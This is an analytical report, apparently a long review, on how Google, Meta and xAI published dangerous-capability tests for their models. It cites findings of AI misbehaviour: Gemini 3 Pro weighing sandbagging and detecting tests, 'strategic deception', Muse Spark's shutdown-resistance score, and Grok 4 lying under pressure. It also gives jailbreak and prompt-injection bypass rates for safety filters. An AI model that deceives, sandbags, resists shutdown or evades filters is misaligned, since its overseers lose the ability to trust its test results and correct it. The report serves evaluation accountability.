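However, on the published knowledge tests, Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than Deep Think on LAB-Bench, a set of questions about laboratory work, and about equally well on a test of virology troubleshooting. But experts who tried to get dangerous help from it found only minimal uplift. The lower verdict could therefore reflect a model that was less useful to attackers, a different threshold, or experts who judged more strictly. Google could have separated these explanations by judging one model under both versions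 of the framework, but the report has no such comparison. A developer that changes a threshold soon after a model may have crossed it invites suspicion, even if it has good reasons.

Google changed its wording again with Argon. In April 2026, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* introduced "tracked capability levels" alongside the critical ones and used one for stealth and situational awareness. According to the summary that Zvi quotes, Google could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was "approaching" this tracked level and the critical levels for cyberattacks and biological weapons. This admission is more serious than any Google had made for an earlier model, because it covers three dangers at once, but it is less precise than the Deep Think verdict. An alert threshold already signals that a model is approaching the critical level, so it is unclear from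 the summary whether Google thought Argon might have reached that level.

Zvi found the table of thresholds "very sloppy and confusing". He also noticed all the large developers moving towards holistic assessments, in which specialists form an overall view from many test results. He thinks this works in a company with a strong safety culture but fails completely in one that only wants to look careful. Fixed scores have weaknesses too, as Google's outgrown cyber challenges show, but outsiders can check them rather than having to trust the developer's overall view.

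Google published no verdicts in April 2025. Its verdicts since then have become fuller and more candid, but they are no easier to check against a fixed threshold.

### How Google ran the tests

Of the five questions, Google has made the clearest progress on the one about test conditions. For Deep Think, it stated that it had tested the model's capabilities without the new safeguards. It also disclosed that it had tested a preliminary version, and explained how that version differed slightly from the released one. Google had announced in May 2025 that it was "taking extra time" over the model's safety evaluations and would start with a small group of trusted testers, as SecurityBrief reported.

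The Gemini 3 Pro report gives more detail, including on repeated attempts, which affect how the cyber scores should be read. Google counts a challenge as solved if the model succeeds at least once in *N* tries. If each try has a chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. A model with a 2% chance per try would solve the challenge 18% of the time with 10 tries, 64% with 50 and 78% with 75, the number of tries Gemini 3 Pro got. Generous limits make sense in a safety test because a real attacker can also keep trying, but they make it risky to compare models that had different limits.

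Google DeepMind warned that Gemini 3 Pro's results were not strictly comparable with those of earlier models, because it had more tries than some of them, more steps per try and additional tools, including web search. Google had earlier reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Think each solved 4 of 12 hard challenges, but in November it gave the earlier figure for Gemini 2.5 models as 6 of 12, without explaining the change. One possible explanation is extra tries, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had 100 per challenge in the November comparison and 50 in the August one.

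Google also disclosed that in two of the eleven challenges Gemini 3 Pro solved, the model used a shortcut that the designers did not intend. Security experts read the records, decided that the model could probably have succeeded without the shortcut, and counted both as solved. This was the cautious choice because it made the model look more dangerous.

Another new subject was whether the model could tell that it was being tested. A model that can tell might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, and make the results unreliable. Google found records in which Gemini 3 Pro reasoned that it was in an artificial environment, and published some of them. In one, the model considered whether to "sandbag" part of its task and decided against it. Google found no case of sandbagging. It did not have to include any of this, and the April 2025 card had nothing like it.

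The Gemini 3.1 Pro card contains much less information about test conditions than the earlier report. Google noted which results came from Deep Think mode and which from the ordinary model, and otherwise relied on that report. But the number of attempts and the tools had changed with each previous generation, so readers cannot use the earlier report to determine what they were for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

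Detail increased again with Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which has sections on elicitation, test awareness and how well the safeguards withstand jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals). Zvi reports that Argon recognised tests much more often than its predecessors and that the evidence on how far this distorted the results is mixed. Better reporting does not help much if the tests are becoming less reliable. The report's description of the safeguards is also still vague, which Zvi attributes to trade secrets.

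In April 2025, Google promised to publish reports on dangerous capabilities regularly. On 29 July 2026, Google DeepMind's page on frontier safety still had only one full report, on Gemini 3 Pro. By then, Google DeepMind's full index of model cards, *Model cards*, included several newer models, among them Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash. Results for a new model may well appear in its card, as they did for 3.1 Pro, but the full account of the methods came about once a year.

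### Outside testers without names

Google first described external testing in some depth in the model card for Deep Think. It worked with "a small set of specialist independent groups", which chose their own methods. In their interim CBRN results, the model gave specific and sometimes usable technical help but also made errors that only an expert would spot. The external tests for deceptive alignment were still running when Google published the card, so Google relied on its own results for that risk.

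The Gemini 3 Pro report summarised external testers' findings for each area. Testers found that the model had "a substantial propensity for strategic deception" in certain limited circumstances. Google's specialists accepted that this might affect users in rare situations, but thought severe harm very unlikely because the model was poor at stealth. Other testers rated its potential for radiological and nuclear misuse as "moderate", the second of four grades. On chemical and biological weapons, testers found that the model could save trained people some time but gave untrained people little help, and sometimes left them worse off than if they had not used it.

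The testers worked on what Google called a "similar earlier version" of the model, and Google judged from its own tests that the final version was not materially more capable. Relying on the earlier version is reasonable if the two were alike, but outsiders can't verify that. They also can't verify who the testers were, because Google refers to them only as "third party evaluator(s)", except for Panoplia Laboratories, whose trial was about older models.

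A commenter on Zvi's blog saw no reason to keep the external testers anonymous, arguing that named testers could confirm the basic facts on the day of release and publish their full reports later. Contracts or security concerns may explain the anonymity, especially for tests involving weapons, but a tester's name reveals nothing about how to build one. Up to November 2025, Google's reports came to include many more findings from external testers, but accountability hardly improved. The Gemini 3.1 Pro card mentions no external tests of dangerous capabilities.

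The Argon report has a section on independent testing for each of the three misuse risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. Google also changed how it released this model, giving it first to a group of trusted cyber defenders while it worked on the safeguards for everyone else, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026). Google said that external red teams had tested those safeguards and that it was taking part in the US government's voluntary scheme for pre-release access to models.

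## Meta's reports on Llama 4 and its successors

Meta's model card for Llama 4 has no score from any dangerous-capability test and no conclusion about chemical or biological weapons. In September 2025 Meta published both for a smaller coding model, Code World Model, and its 2026 reports on the Muse Spark models are much more extensive. But Meta did not release Muse Spark's weights, so outsiders can't download the model to test it themselves, and they depend on Meta's reports more than they did with Llama 4.

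### The "critical risks" paragraphs

Meta's model card on the download site Hugging Face, *Llama-4-Scout-17B-16E*, covers both released Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick. Its "Critical Risks" section, near the end, has one paragraph each on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive (CBRNE) weapons, child safety, and cyberattacks.

On weapons, Meta wrote that it had applied "expert-designed and other targeted evaluations" to assess whether Llama 4 could "meaningfully increase the capabilities of malicious actors". It also reported extra red-teaming for breaches of its content policies. Meta's paragraph gives no results. Its heading lists five kinds of weapon, but the text describes tests for only two, chemical and biological.

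The cyber paragraph is a little more detailed. Meta identified which abilities an attacker would need, built challenges to test for them, and ran these on Llama 4 and on unnamed "peer models". It concluded that the Llama 4 models "do not introduce risk plausibly enabling catastrophic cyber outcomes". This is the card's only conclusion about a dangerous capability. That conclusion is missing from Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, a reworded copy of the card for customers of its Azure cloud service. Microsoft may have dropped the sentence or worked from a different version.

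The card covers only the first of the five questions reasonably well, by showing which dangers Meta looked at. Even there, the Future of Life Institute found no tests of whether the models could speed up AI research or scheme against the people overseeing them. On the other four questions, the card has almost nothing beyond the cyber verdict. Meta gave no scores or baselines, and no threshold for either danger. It did not describe the checkpoint, safeguards or elicitation used in these tests. It mentioned working with "subject-matter experts" but did not name any.

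Meta did give figures elsewhere in the card, including 1,999 tons of greenhouse gas emissions from training and a score of 69.8% for Maverick on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

A reader can infer that Meta ran some biological and chemical tests and decided the results were no reason to hold the models back. The paragraph doesn't show that Llama 4 did badly on those tests, because Meta could have written the same thing whether the model outscored expert virologists or knew nothing about virology.

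Meta described some other testing outside the card. According to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey of public material, the launch announcement introduced Generative Offensive Agent Testing, which simulates a moderately skilled attacker over several turns of conversation. This kind of test can measure how easily an attacker gets a model to violate its rules, but not the extent of the model's knowledge of pathogens.

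### How a test can make a model look weak

Meta's one-sentence conclusion about cyber risk would be more informative if Meta had explained how hard it tried to make the model succeed. In an earlier set of cyber tests, CyberSecEval 2, Meta found that language models scored poorly on tasks that involve exploiting software flaws, and concluded that they were unlikely to upset the balance between attackers and defenders. But when other researchers reran the tests and let the model reason step by step and use tools, the score on one test rose from 5% to 100%, according to Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices.

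The conditions could matter so much because an attacker who wants to exploit a program usually runs it, watches it crash, adjusts the input and tries again. A model that has to answer in one attempt, without tools, must get every detail right without seeing what the program does. Its failure is weak evidence of what it could do for an attacker who gave it a command line and a few hours.

The Llama 4 card omits the cyber scores and does not describe how Meta obtained them. Readers therefore cannot tell whether Meta tested the models thoroughly or repeated the weak method of CyberSecEval 2.

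Meta had published more about cyber risks for Llama 3 than it did for Llama 4. *CyberSecEval 3* (2024) covers eight kinds of risk and applies the tests to Llama 3 and rival models. The new tests cover automated social engineering (tricking people into giving access), help for human hackers, and attacks that a model carries out alone. Stein-Perlman points out that Meta listed the lack of tools and step-by-step reasoning as a limitation but kept the method, and calls the dangerous-capability tests in the main Llama 3 paper perfunctory. Still, Meta had published a method that critics could criticize. The researchers who raised the CyberSecEval 2 score were able to because Meta had released the test, whereas the Llama 4 card includes no test that outsiders can rerun.

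### Why silence matters more with open weights

Google could add filters when it became worried about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, and xAI added them to Grok 4 after its launch. Meta cannot add filters to copies of Llama 4 that people have already downloaded. It offers filters such as Llama Guard and advises developers to use them, but someone who wants help with a weapon can leave them off and train away the model's refusals.

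This makes the missing test conditions more serious. Meta ran its ordinary safety tests on Llama together with Llama Guard 3, which screened both the user's prompts and the model's answers. The card does not specify whether the weapons tests used the same setup. If they did, good results would describe Llama with a filter that an attacker could leave out.

The release is also permanent. If someone finds a dangerous ability in a closed model, the developer can restrict the model or switch it off. With an open model, governments and defenders can still be warned, but the developer can't recall the copies people have downloaded. In mid-2026, more than a year after the release, Hugging Face still counted 15,544 downloads of one version of Scout in a month. So the best time to publish the results was before the weights went online, when Meta could still have changed its decision in response to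 a worrying score.

Meta set out its policy for releasing models in its Frontier AI Framework, which AGORA's *Meta Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* (2025) dates to 3 February 2025, two months before Llama 4. Meta uses threat modelling and evaluations to decide who gets access to a model and whether to develop it further. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Meta's intention to "continue to openly release models to the ecosystem" and to go on sharing relevant information through model cards and research papers. The framework listed six catastrophic outcomes, all in cybersecurity or in chemical and biological weapons, including the automated takeover of a well-defended corporate network. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticised the framework for having "no details on risk assessment".

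Meta argues that openness is itself a form of transparency. Anyone who can download a model can inspect and test it without asking permission or trusting the developer's figures. This is true, and it makes up for part of what the Llama 4 card lacks. A biosecurity group could run its own pathogen questions on Maverick, which it couldn't do so freely with a closed model that blocks such questions or bans the account. But outsiders can test the model only after its release, too late for the results to prevent it, and they don't have Meta's private tests.

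Another argument is that a model should be judged before release by how much more harm becomes possible with it than without it. That may be almost none, even if the model is fairly capable. If an attacker can already download three models that are at least as good at biology, releasing a fourth barely changes what the attacker can do, while legitimate users gain another free tool.

The logic is sound, but it depends on comparing the model with others on dangerous tasks, and Meta published no such comparison for Llama 4. The argument is also weakest for a model that leads its field, since no other model equals it. In the card, Meta claimed "industry-leading performance" for Llama 4 in understanding text and images. That claim makes it harder to assume that other models matched Llama 4 on dangerous tasks, though it doesn't prove that Llama 4 led in biology.

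### Code World Model

Meta made the comparison explicitly a few months later for Code World Model (CWM), a model for writing and reasoning about code. CWM has 32 billion parameters, compared with Maverick's 400 billion. On 24 September, Song, Ney and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Code World Model Preparedness Report* that CWM posed no frontier risks beyond those of existing AI models, and Meta released the weights. Stein-Perlman judged this the best evaluation report Meta had published. The figures below come from a later version of the report, dated 11 May 2026 (Meta, 2026).

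Meta compared CWM with three open models: its own Llama 4 Maverick, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The cyber tests included Cybench, a public set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges. Each model had ten 15-minute attempts at each challenge and could run commands and Python code. CWM solved 10 challenges, Maverick 7, Qwen3-Coder 10 and gpt-oss 11. Meta also had the models attack ten practice machines from Hack The Box, a training site for security testers, and gave them the answer to any step they failed so that they could try the next. None of the models took over a machine. CWM completed 41% of the steps on average, the lowest share of the four.

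For the biology tests, Meta went beyond published exams and worked with Frontier Design Group and other outside experts to write questions about growing, processing and storing dangerous agents. It based the questions on harmless organisms with similar properties, and it published the scores but not the questions. On 200 questions with a single correct answer, CWM scored 69.5% and gpt-oss 76.5%. Reporting on weapons tests might help an attacker, but a percentage contains no laboratory method. Unless the Llama 4 tests were very different, Meta could have published their scores in April too.

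The report also included some of the numbers missing from the Llama 4 card, because Maverick was one of the comparison models. The table lists them alongside the results Meta later published for Muse Spark.

| Test | Human experts | Llama 4 Maverick | CWM | Muse Spark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology troubleshooting | 33.0% | 41.8% | 32.7% | 54.4% |
| Human pathogens | 31.0% | 39.4% | 31.2% | 55.7% |
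| Virology troubleshooting | 22.0% | 27.3% | 23.8% | 49.7% |
| Cybench hacking challenges | No score | 17.5% in ten attempts | 25.0% in ten attempts | 65.4% in one attempt |

Maverick scored above the typical expert on all three biology tests. The lead is outside the margin of error only in molecular biology, where Maverick's score was 41.8% give or take 6.7 points. As with the pathogen test discussed at the start, such scores don't show that a model could guide a beginner through making a weapon. They do show that the silence in April 2025 covered results a biosecurity specialist would have wanted to see. (Meta may not have run these particular tests on Llama 4 before releasing it.)

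CWM scored close to the experts and usually below the other models. It did not have the highest score outright on any dangerous-capability test for which Meta published a table. These results support Meta's argument about added risk fairly well, at least for the models as Meta tested them.

Meta was unusually open about those conditions. It published each model's settings, tried several system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives) and reported the best result. It warned that giving the models only basic tools might understate their hacking ability, and that it had not tested them against a realistic corporate network with active defenders. It also disclosed that gpt-oss sometimes gave general advice on a hacking challenge instead of attempting it, which probably lowered that model's score. If so, CWM trailed the strongest open model by more than the table shows.

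However, Meta left out malicious fine-tuning, in which an attacker retrains the model to remove its refusals or teach it harmful skills. Meta assumed that a malicious user "is not an expert in large language model development". Stein-Perlman called this reasoning "totally wrong" for an open model. The attacker doesn't need to be an expert, because any expert can retrain the model once and publish the new weights for everyone else. Meta acknowledged that other open-model projects, including OpenAI's, had explored such fine-tuning, and said it would try this in future.

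How much this omission matters depends on the kind of retraining. Removing refusals would probably change little, since CWM already seldom refused these questions. Meta had also released checkpoints from several stages of training, including one from before the fine-tuning in which developers normally teach a model to refuse. The effect of teaching the model new skills is less certain. Stein-Perlman was unsure how much it mattered, because attackers can retrain the existing open models too. This reasoning assumes that all the models would improve by about the same amount. CWM's specialised training in how programs behave might help it learn hacking faster than the others, and Meta's tests can't rule that out.

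The report also has smaller gaps. Outsiders helped to write the tests, but Meta ran them and reported no independent evaluation of the results. The only chemistry test was a multiple-choice exam. Meta also checked whether CWM resisted correction or sought power, found nothing concerning, and withheld the results because it thought the research too immature to interpret. It did disclose that these tests existed and why it withheld the results, which is more than it disclosed in the Llama 4 card.

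### Muse Spark

Meta announced Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 as a proprietary model, unlike the open Llama models. According to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg said that the Muse family would also include new open models. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is dated 28 April, 20 days after the announcement. An earlier version may have existed, since Meta changed the date on the CWM report months after first publishing it.

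The report is the first in a series that Meta promised in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the second version of its safety policy. For each open or closed frontier release, Meta promises to publish its risk assessment, results, safeguards and reasons for deployment "in a timely manner", but sets no deadline. It also promises to explain, as far as it safely can, why it has withheld anything, which the Seoul commitments do not require. In *Scaling How We Build Test Advanced AI*, Meta added that the reports would show where its evaluations had fallen short.

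Meta concluded that Muse Spark without safeguards probably reached the "high risk" category for chemical and biological weapons. In Meta's framework, this means that releasing the model could contribute substantially to at least one of the attack scenarios the framework defines. Meta then added refusals, systems to detect persistent misuse, and long-term monitoring, and judged the remaining risk "moderate or lower". It had not published a risk rating for these weapons with Llama 4.

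The framework sets some fixed numerical thresholds, which Google's reports mostly lack. If a model solves fewer than 75% of simple hacking challenges in every category, with ten attempts at each challenge, Meta rates its cyber risk "moderate or lower". If the model reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates the risk "high" and tests the model on harder tasks, such as breaking into a network of several machines.

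These rules let an outsider partly follow the judgement on Muse Spark. The model solved 65.4% of Cybench in a single attempt. Ten attempts can't lower that figure, so the model probably passed 75% in at least one category. But it completed none of the ten scenarios in the harder CyScenarioBench, and Meta kept its cyber rating at "moderate or lower". A critic might call one benchmark of ten scenarios thin support for that rating, but the Llama 4 card didn't include the evidence needed to make that kind of objection.

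Meta also requires, for example, that a model at this risk level refuse or answer safely on at least 80% of BioTIER, a set of questions that could help someone develop a biological weapon, and on at least 40% when attackers try to get round the safeguards. Muse Spark scored 98.0% without such attacks. The safeguards look weaker against persistent users. In a test of disallowed requests, an automated attacker that adapted its approach over several turns succeeded 44.6% of the time against Muse Spark, compared with 37.6% against GPT-5.4 and 31.7% against Claude Opus 4.6. The test isn't specific to weapons, so it doesn't directly estimate how often an attacker would get help with a pathogen.

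Meta published other unflattering results. On a test of agentic misalignment, which covers behaviour such as resisting a shutdown, Muse Spark scored 47.7, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0, the best possible result. Meta also named an external tester, Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models. Apollo found that Muse Spark recognised tests as tests more often than any model it had examined before. Meta then found that this awareness had affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities. It conceded that a sufficiently sophisticated model could make its test results look credible, and that behavioural tests alone can't rule this out.

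The newer reports also cover changes to the model. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers a mode in which several copies of the model work on a problem together, and keeps the original model's risk ratings. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* covers the next version and includes pre-deployment interviews with the model.

### What changed when Meta closed the weights

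Meta reported in more depth between April 2025 and April 2026, but first for a small open model and then for a large closed one. The move to closed weights matters for the Muse Spark report because Meta's "moderate or lower" rating relies on safeguards that work only while Meta runs the model. If the weights were released, anyone who downloaded them could remove the refusals and escape Meta's monitoring, and would then have a model that is "high risk" by Meta's own assessment.

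The argument about added risk might not have prevented that rating. Meta compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open models on tests of the hardest steps in an attack. Muse Spark scored 50.0 on biological threats, while the best open model scored 56.3. They tied at 92.0 on carrying out an operation, and Muse Spark led by 66.7 to 53.3 on chemical threats. Under the reasoning Meta used for CWM, Muse Spark might add little biological risk, because people could already download a model that did better on that test. But Meta rated chemical and biological weapons together, and it rated Muse Spark "high risk" for them.

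The second framework helps to explain this. It still calls for comparisons with similar models, but as context. It covers catastrophic outcomes that attackers could not bring about with existing tools "without access to general-purpose AI", so a model can count as dangerous even if several others are just as dangerous. This standard is stricter, and under it a new release can't be excused on the grounds that the last one was just as dangerous.

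The framework also corrects the omission in the CWM report. Before releasing a model's weights, Meta commits to training the model on the relevant dangerous skills to measure how capable it can become, and to assuming that attackers can retrain it too. Meta can skip that test for a closed model like Muse Spark, but skipping it for the open Muse models that Zuckerberg promised would break its own policy.

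## xAI's reports on Grok 4 and its successors

xAI published no safety document for Grok 4 during the model's first six weeks. The card it then released had more test results than Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Meta's card for Llama 4. They included biology scores far above those of human experts, yet xAI judged the overall risk to be low. Its cards have since grown from eight pages to more than forty. The two newest cover refusals and hacking in more depth, but leave out tests on which an earlier Grok model had done badly.

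### Six weeks without a document

Two safety researchers at rival companies complained publicly. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave to work at OpenAI, wrote that he had been reluctant to comment because he worked for a competitor, but he called the episode "completely irresponsible," according to Al-Sibai in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal*. He wrote that xAI had released no system card and no information about dangerous-capability tests, and that it was unclear whether Grok had received any safety training. He added that the chatbot gave advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods.

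Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release "reckless". He accepted that Google and OpenAI had problems with their own safety reporting, but said that they, unlike xAI, at least did something to assess their models before release and documented what they found.

Both men's employers benefit if customers distrust Grok. But anyone could check their central claim, that no document existed, and xAI did not answer when Nolan asked about one. Barak's claim about dangerous advice was harder to verify. Al-Sibai reported that an anonymous poster on the forum LessWrong had tested the chatbot and found "no meaningful safety guardrails". In August xAI conceded that earlier generations of Grok had shown "a willingness to facilitate serious criminal activity".

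Dan Hendrycks, the xAI adviser, replied that it was "false" to claim the company had run no dangerous-capability tests. If he was right, xAI had done something to assess the model, contrary to Marks's claim, but it had still documented nothing, as Marks said. The reply didn't address Barak's doubt about safety training, since testing what a model knows about weapons doesn't teach it to refuse. Hendrycks gave no results, so outsiders couldn't tell what xAI had done about them. Nolan reported that Marks asked whether the results "would seem to necessitate additional safeguards".

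In the August card, xAI wrote that it had added filters against bioweapons because of Grok 4's strong biological capabilities, so by its own reasoning the results called for more safeguards. xAI had a reason to add the filters in July if Hendrycks was referring to similar results from before the launch. If the biology tests came later, xAI launched the model without knowing that it needed the filters.

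The tests in the card hint at which ones he meant. Hendrycks, the company's adviser, co-authored four of the benchmarks xAI used (the Virology Capabilities Test, WMDP, MASK and AgentHarm), so he knew how to test for these dangers.

### The eight-page card

xAI offered Grok 4 both through an API, which lets companies build the model into their own software, and through its consumer website and apps. xAI tested the two versions separately on biology and chemistry.

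The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory experiments with viruses. Grok 4 scored 60% through the API and 71% in the web version, while human experts scored 22.1%. In BioLP-Bench, the model must find the mistake in the written instructions for a common laboratory procedure. Grok 4 scored 47% through the API and 44% in the web version, while experts scored 38.4%. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a multiple-choice exam on knowledge useful for both legitimate work and attacks. Grok 4 answered 87–88% of the biology questions correctly, 83–85% of the chemistry questions and 79% of the cybersecurity questions. xAI gave no human baseline for WMDP.

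The 11-point gap between the two virology scores is odd because both versions run the same model, and xAI did not explain it. The web version may have had tools, such as internet search, that the tested API version lacked, in which case the lower score understates what an ordinary customer could get. xAI also used only the questions without images, and did not state whether the experts' 22.1% refers to those questions or to the full test. Grok 4's lead is so large that it probably beats the experts either way, but the size of the lead is uncertain.

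xAI tested Grok 4's hacking ability with CyBench, the set of 40 challenges that Meta also used for Code World Model. Grok 4 solved 43% of them, or about 17, with tools for running code but no hints about the intermediate steps. xAI did not state how many attempts the model had at each challenge.

xAI then went beyond what this test supports, writing that "third-party testing" had shown Grok 4 to be worse than a human professional at carrying out a complete cyberattack. It gave no name, score or description of the test. xAI added special filters for biology and chemistry but judged its ordinary refusal policy enough for cyber risks, because models were still much weaker than professionals at complete attacks. An outsider therefore has to trust an unnamed tester to accept that Grok 4 needed no cyber filter. The tester may have been the UK AI Security Institute, but xAI deleted the passage about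 the Institute within days of publishing the card.

xAI did not test Grok 4 on radiological or nuclear weapons at all. It argued that governments restrict the relevant information, so models are less likely to have learned it, and that the materials for a nuclear weapon are hard to get. The point about materials is strong for nuclear weapons. It is weaker for radiological ones, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion and don't require weapons-grade uranium or plutonium. And whether a model has picked up restricted information is something that testers can check, as Google's did for Gemini 3 Pro.

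The card also covers behaviour that could make a model hard to control. The main test for this is MASK, a set of 1,000 questions that measure whether a model lies under pressure. The tester questions the model in a situation where lying would be advantageous, then asks about the same fact in a neutral setting to establish what the model "believes", and compares the two answers. Grok 4 lied on 43% of the questions, even when instructed to be honest.

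That figure may understate how often Grok 4 lied. An answer counts as a lie only if the model answers consistently in the neutral setting, but xAI divided the number of lies by the total number of questions. If Grok 4 had held a consistent belief on 800 of the 1,000 questions, for example, it would have contradicted that belief on 430 of them, or 54%. xAI did not publish the number of questions on which Grok 4 held a consistent belief.

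xAI ran one small test of persuasion, a game called MakeMeSay in which Grok 4 had 15 turns to trick a weaker xAI model into saying a secret word. Grok 4 won 12% of the games. The card includes no test of whether Grok 4 could speed up AI research or evade the people overseeing it.

xAI did better on test conditions. It tested the versions that customers were using and removed the safeguards for the capability tests. It didn't explain what removing them involved, though. A developer can easily switch off filters and standing instructions, but refusal training is part of the model itself, and any refusals that remained would have lowered the scores.

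### From expert-beating scores to "low risk"

xAI called biology the "area of highest concern" and concluded that, with its safeguards, Grok 4 presented a low risk overall. The card does not state a threshold that connects the scores to this verdict.

The two statements can both be true. The tests measure knowledge, and xAI notes that a high score does not necessarily mean a higher risk. A model that outperforms virologists could be fairly safe if attackers can almost never get that knowledge from it. Google had made a similar argument for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think earlier that month. But for a model this capable, the verdict is sound only if the safeguards work, and the card contains much less evidence about the safeguards than about the model's knowledge of biology.

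Grok 4's first safeguard was a refusal policy in the system prompt. xAI tested it with thousands of harmful requests and used another model to judge the answers. Grok 4 answered 0% of the plain requests and at most 1% of those with a jailbreak. xAI rounded to whole percentages, so Grok 4 could have answered up to 19 of 4,000 requests and still been reported at 0%.

xAI wrote in the card that these requests covered six languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Russian. Three months later, it disclosed in the Grok 4.1 card that an error had restricted the earlier tests to English. In tests with all six languages, Grok 4.1 answered 7% of the plain requests, up from 0% for Grok 4. Part of that increase may come from the new model, but Grok 4's 0% does not show how well it refused requests in Russian or Chinese. xAI deserves credit for reporting the mistake, which outsiders could not have discovered.

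The second safeguard was a set of filters that blocked requests about certain steps in making biological and chemical weapons. xAI did not report how often they worked. It first published such figures with Grok 4.1, whose filter missed 3% of direct requests for restricted biological knowledge and none of those for chemical knowledge. When the requests included a prompt injection (text written to manipulate the filter), it missed 20% of the biological requests and 12% of the chemical ones. xAI described this filter as "new and more robust", which suggests that Grok 4's was weaker.

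A filter that misses one in five disguised requests is still useful, because the model behind it may refuse them. Grok 4.1 answered 2% of requests with a jailbreak in the user's message. If the two layers failed independently, an attacker would get past both in 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.4% of attempts. Over 100 different attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.996^100, or about 33%. This is only an illustration, because the two figures come from different sets of requests and xAI might ban the user before the hundredth attempt. On the other hand, the failures may not be independent, since a disguise that gets past the filter may also get past the model.

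So Grok 4's risk may have been low, but xAI did not publish enough to show it.

### A higher score and a milder verdict

xAI has published cards for at least five later models. After Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1 in 2025 came xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) in April, SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) in July and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) in August. (SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and the company now trades as SpaceXAI.) No card for a Grok 4.7 has come to light. Grok 4.8 was still unreleased on 10 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026).

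The cards now come out much sooner after launch. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch of Grok 4.5 on 8 July, and the model's card is dated six days later. SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) says Grok 4.6 went on sale in the European Union on 12 August, the same date as its card.

The table shows the main scores as each card first reported them. The Grok 4 scores are for the API version. For models that can answer with or without reasoning first, the scores are with reasoning.

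| Test | Human experts | Grok 4 | Grok 4 Fast | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22% | 60% | 54.5% | 61% | 54% | 65.5% | 67.4% |
| BioLP-Bench | 38% | 47% | 39% | 37% | No score | No score | No score |
| WMDP, biology | 61% | 87% | 85.2% | 87% | 91% | 90.9% | 90.0% |
| WMDP, chemistry | 43% | 83% | 77.5% | 84% | 90% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
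| CyBench | No score | 43% | 30% | 39% | 53% | No score | No score |
| MASK (share of lies) | No score | 43% | 47% | 49% | 27%, modified test | 0.67%, new scoring | 1.90%, new scoring |
| AgentHarm (harmful tasks not refused) | No score | 14% | 8% | 14% | 30% | No score | No score |
| AgentDojo (successful attacks) | No score | 2% | 0% | 5% | 33% | No score | No score |

xAI first included a full column of human baselines in the Grok 4.1 card. This was an improvement because the column also showed where the model trailed people. Grok 4.1 scored 34% on FigQA, a test of reading scientific figures, compared with 77% for humans. xAI cautioned that the baselines probably understate what an expert with experience of the exact question could do.

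The Grok 4.20 card kept the column of experts' scores, but the cards for Grok 4.5 and 4.6 dropped it. The Grok 4.5 card reports a virology score of 65.5% without the experts' score from the older cards, which is about a third as high.

xAI's conclusions changed over the same period. The Grok 4 Fast card repeated the "low risk" verdict, and the Grok 4.1 card had no overall verdict. For Grok 4.20, xAI wrote that the model with safeguards did not pose "significantly more risk than prior generations". That is a weak assurance, since several small increases can add up to a large one if each new model only has to be about as safe as the last.

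The language became milder still with Grok 4.5. In August 2025, a virology score of 60% was part of why xAI put biology at the top of its concerns. In July 2026, SpaceXAI described the knowledge of a model that scored 65.5% as "solid but sub-threshold". There may be good reasons for the difference, since xAI had adopted a new safety policy, the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), and the newer score seems to include the image questions that xAI had left out for Grok 4. (In the Grok 4.20 card, xAI gave Grok 4's virology score as 55% instead of 60%, without explanation.) But the Grok 4.5 card does not state the threshold. The framework is supposed to set out quantitative thresholds, and SpaceXAI refers to it in the Grok 4.6 card, again without repeating the number that the model had stayed below.

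SpaceXAI's explanation of the verdict also leaves out beginners, who are usually the main concern in safety frameworks, and neither card contains a conclusion about them. The company wrote that the scores indicated limited practical help for an "already-trained actor". A trained virologist has less to gain from a model than a beginner does, so a model that gives the virologist little help could still give the beginner a great deal.

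The filters, on which the original "low risk" verdict depended, now seem to cover fewer products. In August and September 2025 xAI wrote that they were in place "across all product surfaces", meaning wherever people could use the model. SpaceXAI writes that Grok 4.5 "may be augmented" with such filters and that Grok 4.6 has them on only "some deployment surfaces". The company may have replaced them elsewhere with better refusal training, but it has not published a comparison, or any miss rates for the filters since November 2025.

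### Why the scores for agents got worse

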